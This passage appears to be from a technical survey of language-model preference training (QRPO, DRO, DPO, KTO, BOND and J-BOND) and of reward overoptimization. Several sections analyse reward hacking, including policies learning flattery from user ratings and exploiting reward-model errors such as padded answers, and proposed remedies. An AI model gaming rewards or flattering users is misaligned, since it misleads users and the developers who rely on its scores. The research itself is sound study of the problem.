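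QRPO also can't replace DRO for learning from user feedback alone. To find a response's quantile, developers have to generate other responses to the same prompt and score them. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 per prompt. Users have rated only one response to each prompt, so developers need a reward model or some other automatic score for the rest, which DRO was meant to avoid.

QRPO has been tested on a larger scale than DRO. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open Swiss language models, describes using QRPO for the released 8B and 70B versions, with ten reference responses per prompt. QRPO and DPO gave similar results at 8B, and QRPO was better at 70B. The next release used DPO, mostly in an online form.

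### Whether offline training is enough

DRO, QRPO and the original forms of DPO and KTO can all be trained offline. This saves computing, but recent results suggest that it often works less well than online training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares offline and online DPO directly on the 8B model. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the model scored 80.2% before training with DPO and 80.0% after offline DPO. Online DPO raised the score to 86.1%, about the same as reinforcement learning with automatic checks. On a second test with longer conversations, offline DPO raised the score from 74.0% to 77.2%, while online DPO raised it to 81.4%.

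The offline responses came from 24 other models and were scored by a different judge, so the online and offline runs differed in more than timing. Online training by itself was not always better. On the 70B model, it led to short, brittle responses, so the developers had to run offline DPO first.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, found a similar gap for KTO. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, online versions of DPO, KTO and the reinforcement learning method GRPO had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline versions. Liu and colleagues then changed the offline versions by regularly replacing the reference policy with a recent copy of the model being trained and limiting how much any single token's log-ratio could affect training. With these changes, offline training matched online training and ran up to six times faster.

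This worked only when the reference policy was already fairly likely to generate the training responses. User feedback may meet that condition, since the deployed model wrote the answers that its users rate. Recent ratings should therefore be more useful than ratings of a much older model's answers, although neither KTO's nor DRO's original experiments tested this.

### Reward hacking without a reward model

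Leaving out the reward model removes one source of error, but the policy can still exploit flaws in the ratings. If users give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them, both DRO and KTO will make flattery more likely. Neither DRO's value network nor KTO's reference point will correct this.

DPO's loss also depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely. If the preferred response has a log-ratio of −3 and the rejected one −8, the gap of 5 favors the preferred response, but that response is only about a twentieth as likely as it was before training. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may be unlike anything in the data. Matrenok and colleagues describe this drift as a cause of unstable training. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO can also make desirable responses less likely if the learning rate is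 too high.

DRO and QRPO give each rated response a fixed target, so the loss penalizes overshooting the target as well as falling short of it. This should limit the drift, but it does not control how the model distributes probability among unrated responses.

The DRO experiments provide only indirect evidence about overoptimization. The win rate against SFT was 70.5% with the penalty τ at 0.1, compared with 78.9% at 1.0. The weaker penalty may have let the policy drift too far, or it may have made training less stable. Richemond and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and reported the best one, so their results would not show a later decline. Ji and colleagues trained DRO for up to five passes through the data, and their best checkpoint came after the first pass.

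Length bias is another possible problem. DRO might avoid it because it uses the reward values directly, like the methods that showed less length bias in Matrenok and colleagues' tests. But DRO's published win rates are not corrected for length, and several of the sample answers printed with them are longer than KTO's.

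## BOND: training a model to imitate Best-of-N

BOND (Best-of-N distillation) trains the policy to imitate the responses Best-of-N would return. It starts from a formula for how often Best-of-N returns each response.

### The Best-of-N distribution

Let p be a response's reward quantile, which, as in QRPO, is its rank from 0 to 1 among the reference policy's responses. Best-of-N returns this response if one of the N draws produces it and the other N − 1 draws are all worse. The others are all worse with probability p^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the one that produced it, so

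π_BoN(y) = π₀(y) · N · p^(N−1)

With N = 4, a median response becomes half as likely as before, one at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely, and one at the 10th percentile almost disappears. No response can become more than N times as likely.

The formula assumes that the pool never contains the same response twice and that no two responses have equal rewards. Short answers often break the first assumption. If the model gives the best answer 20% of the time, Best-of-4 returns it 59% of the time, which is 2.95 times as often, not 4 times. To cover such cases, Sessa and colleagues replace N with a correction factor between 1 and N.

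The formula also shows how far Best-of-N moves from the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of log( N · p^(N−1) ) over the responses that Best-of-N returns. For the highest of N random ranks, log p averages −1/N, so

KL(π_BoN ‖ π₀) = log N − (N−1)/N

This is 0.64 nats at N = 4 and 3.17 at N = 64 (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). The result is exact under the same two assumptions and otherwise an upper limit. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets right half the time, the KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large N is.

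Best-of-N is also a special case of RLHF. Its distribution is the exact solution of the RLHF objective when the reward is log p and the penalty strength β is 1/(N−1). Choosing N therefore sets the penalty strength, which is 1/3 at N = 4 and 1/63 at N = 64. This reward does more to discourage bad responses than to encourage excellent ones, since log p rises by 3.9 between the 1st percentile and the median but by only 0.7 from the median to the top.

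### How BOND matches the distribution

BOND trains the policy π to match π_BoN as closely as possible. KL divergence can measure the distance in either direction, and the direction affects what the policy learns.

The forward KL, KL(π_BoN ‖ π), averages over the responses that Best-of-N returns. Minimizing it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on those responses, which some developers, including Llama 2's, were already doing. The policy learns to cover everything that Best-of-N might return, but it can spread its probability too widely.

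The backward KL, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), averages over the policy's own responses and penalizes those that Best-of-N would rarely return. Reducing it is equivalent to reinforcement learning with log p as the reward. The policy concentrates on responses that Best-of-N often returns, but it may lose variety. BOND minimizes a weighted average of the forward and backward KL, called the Jeffreys divergence.

Sessa and colleagues tested the mix of forward and backward KL on XSum, a summarization dataset, with a T5 policy and N set to 4, 8 and 16. Weighting the two equally reduced both divergences and raised the average log rank of the summaries about as much as the backward KL alone did. The forward KL alone raised it less.

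BOND estimates p by sampling other responses from the reference policy (16 per prompt in the XSum runs) and counting how many score no higher. When N is large, small errors in this estimate cause large errors in the target. At N = 64, mistaking a response at the 90th percentile for one at the 95th makes its target probability about 30 times too high. The forward KL also needs N samples for every training example.

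Repeating a small step avoids both problems. If a policy matches Best-of-2 from the reference policy, taking the best of two of its responses is the same as Best-of-4 from the reference policy. Each round doubles N, so six rounds reach 64. BOND therefore keeps an anchor, which starts as the reference policy. Each round trains the policy toward Best-of-2 of the anchor, then replaces the anchor with the new policy. On XSum, runs with a fixed N leveled off, while the repeated version kept improving and had about the same reward as the fixed-N runs at a given KL divergence. The doubling is exact only if every round matches its target exactly, so the N reached in a real run is unknown.

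### J-BOND, the practical version

Sessa and colleagues used the J-BOND version on larger models. For each prompt, the anchor generates two responses and the policy generates one. Supervised fine-tuning on the better of the anchor's two responses reduces the forward KL. For the backward KL, the policy's response receives a penalty of log 16, or 2.77, only if it scores below both of the anchor's responses.

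The number 16 makes the penalty correct on average for a median response. Such a response loses to one anchor sample half the time and to both a quarter of the time. Its average reward is therefore −log 16 / 4 = −log 2, which is the same as log p at p = 0.5. At other ranks the average is −log 16 · (1 − p)², which only approximates log p:

| Rank p of the response | Ideal reward, log p | Average J-BOND reward |
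|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.72 |
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.03 |

The approximation is good between the 10th percentile and the median, but it penalizes the very worst responses too little and barely separates good responses from excellent ones. The supervised half of the training still favors the better of two good responses.

J-BOND moves the anchor's weights gradually toward the policy's weights, going 2% of the way after each training step in the main experiments. Copying the policy into the anchor every 50 steps gave the same reward on Gemma 7B but a much higher KL divergence.

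Each training step generates three responses per prompt, and the finished model generates only one per answer. With the batches of 128 prompts that Sessa and colleagues used, a run of 5,000 steps would generate 1.92 million responses. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses for every answer, so its extra responses would reach the same total after 128,000 answers. This count leaves out the compute needed to update the model, but a widely used model would save enough compute to cover that too.

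### Results on Gemma 7B

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, run at KL penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE with any of the four penalties. Its reward kept rising throughout training while its KL divergence grew steadily. They count it as an advantage that developers don't have to choose a penalty in advance, but developers still have to choose when to stop training, which also determines how far the policy drifts.

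The reward in this comparison came from the reward model that guided the training, so it can't show whether either method was exploiting that model's errors. Separate tests provide better evidence. Gemini judged the responses against those of three Mistral models on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, and four benchmarks measured accuracy:

| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
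| Against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6% | 31.2% |
| GSM8K | 45.4% | 54.2% |
| MATH | 26.8% | 28.0% |
| Big-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 53.3% | 54.1% |

J-BOND did better on every test, but the judge's scores were nearly equal. The clear gains were on GSM8K and GPQA. Sessa and colleagues gave no margins of error, and they reported the best checkpoint of each method, which would hide any decline later in training.

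### Use in Google's Gemma models

Google used J-BOND to train the open models Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1, according to the 2024 preprint by Sessa and colleagues. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning phase based on "improved versions" of BOND and two related methods, WARM and WARP. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and WARP averages those of several policies. The report doesn't explain the improvements or measure how much BOND contributed. Gemma 3 also learned from a larger teacher model, so its gains over Gemma 2 are not evidence for BOND in particular.

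Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) neither names nor cites BOND. It describes the post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added thinking mode in which the model reasons before it answers. It lists Sessa as a core contributor and Severyn as a contributor. Google may well have kept some form of BOND, but the report does not confirm it.

### Other ways to distill Best-of-N

Two other groups published similar methods in the same year. Variational Best-of-N (vBoN), by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, has the same target distribution but uses only the backward KL and a fixed N. On Gemma 7B, Sessa and colleagues found that J-BOND had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than a modified vBoN at five values of N from 4 to 512. The published vBoN estimates ranks from many samples per prompt, which they considered too computationally demanding at this scale, so they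 used J-BOND's two-sample penalty instead. The result supports J-BOND's moving anchor and mixed divergence, but it doesn't show how J-BOND compares with vBoN as published.

BoNBoN, by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, combines supervised fine-tuning on the best response with preference optimization on best-worst pairs. Its theoretical analysis also gives a reason to imitate Best-of-N. According to Pukdee and colleagues' summary, no other distribution has a higher win rate against the original model at the same KL divergence. But wins are judged by the reward, so this result does not guarantee better responses when the reward is wrong.

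### Whether ranks resist reward hacking

The 2024 preprint conjectures that BOND's reward is more robust to reward hacking than the reward in standard RLHF, because it depends only on rank and mainly discourages bad responses. The ICLR version repeats the conjecture but does not test it. Testing it would require training well past the best checkpoint and tracking quality with human judges or an independent reward model.

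Using ranks does limit how much an answer can gain from an inflated reward score. Suppose good answers score 3, but a flaw in the reward model gives a padded answer a score of 8. With β = 0.1, the RLHF solution multiplies the padded answer's probability by e⁵⁰ relative to the good ones. Best-of-64 can make it at most 64 times as likely as before, however high it scores. QRPO's quantile rewards also don't depend on the size of the gap between scores.

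But using ranks doesn't correct a wrong order. If the padded answer scored 3.01 instead of 8, it would still rank above every good answer, and Best-of-N would still choose it whenever it appeared in the pool. In repeated BOND, the limit on how much more likely the padded answer can become also doubles with each round.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* analyzes this situation. It first converts the reward model's scores to ranks, and finds that true quality can still rise with N and then fall. The paper calls this pattern inevitable, but its theorem shows only that true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. Depending on the reward model, more samples may therefore help throughout, hurt throughout, help and then hurt, or hurt and then help.

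A simple example shows how a small flaw can produce the rise and fall. Let a response's true quality equal its rank, except that the top 1% are worthless responses that fool the reward model. The average quality under Best-of-N is then N/(N+1) · 0.99^(N+1):

| Perfect rounds of BOND | Equivalent N | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.08 |

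After six rounds, nearly all the improvement is gone, even though the average rank under the reward model rose every round. The loss comes entirely from the reward model ranking the top responses in the wrong order, so using ranks instead of scores would not prevent it.

### Why Best-of-N gets worse with too many samples

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described this pattern in their 2023 paper "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization". They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its labels. When Best-of-N chose responses by a small model's scores, the large model's scores for those responses first rose and then fell as N increased. The large model's score followed the curve d · (a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the small model.

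Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the decline in terms of two quantities. One is ε, the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's responses. The other is coverage, C, which measures how much more likely a good policy makes its responses than the reference policy does. A low C means that the reference policy already writes good responses fairly often. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that Best-of-N falls short of the good policy by at most about

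C/N + ε · √N

The first term shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows because Best-of-N can multiply the probability of a rare response by up to N, including one that the reward model greatly overrates. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is lowest when N is about 160. At N = 10,000 the second term alone is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing if quality runs from 0 to 1.

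This is a worst-case guarantee, and Best-of-N will do better with many reward models. But Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases, even the ideal N leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method leaves one proportional to ε, which is smaller when the reward model is accurate. Best-of-N comes close to the best possible result only under a stricter condition, that no response is far more likely under the good policy than under the reference policy.

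### Proposed remedies

Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which raises a response's probability only in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. Extreme scores are therefore less decisive than in the RLHF solution, where probability rises exponentially with the score. They prove that the method's guarantee does not get worse as N grows.

They tested the new method on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples per problem. When a weak reward model with 1.4 billion parameters chose the answer, Best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the model's ordinary answers, while the new method roughly matched them. With reward models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, Best-of-N raised accuracy by 12% to 13% and the new method did no better, so improving the reward model helped far more than improving the selection rule.

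Other remedies leave the scores unchanged and limit how strongly selection favors high ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studies Soft Best-of-N, which picks randomly from the pool but favors high scores, and introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws the pool size at random. Its tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the selection strength at which true quality peaks. This requires some responses with both true ratings and reward model scores.

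A more recent approach estimates where the reward model is unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its predictions are poor for unusual responses, so they subtract the prediction error from the reward. The table shows accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, first at the best N and then at N = 512:

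| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Big-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Caution penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three tests, although Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on GSM8K problems. But on MATH-500 and Big-Bench Hard, selection worked best without the reward model's score. The reward model came from the same OASST family as the weak one in Huang and colleagues' experiment, so a strong reward model would probably produce less steep declines.

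These remedies work by choosing among several candidates at inference, but a model trained with BOND writes only one response. To protect that model, developers would have to correct the rewards during training, for instance by subtracting the caution penalty before J-BOND compares its three responses. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested this.

For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind instead improved the rewards themselves. It used averaged reward models trained on human feedback, along with the results of running code and the known answers to math problems. Such checks can rank right answers above wrong ones, but they aren't available for most conversation, which still needs a reward model to rank responses.
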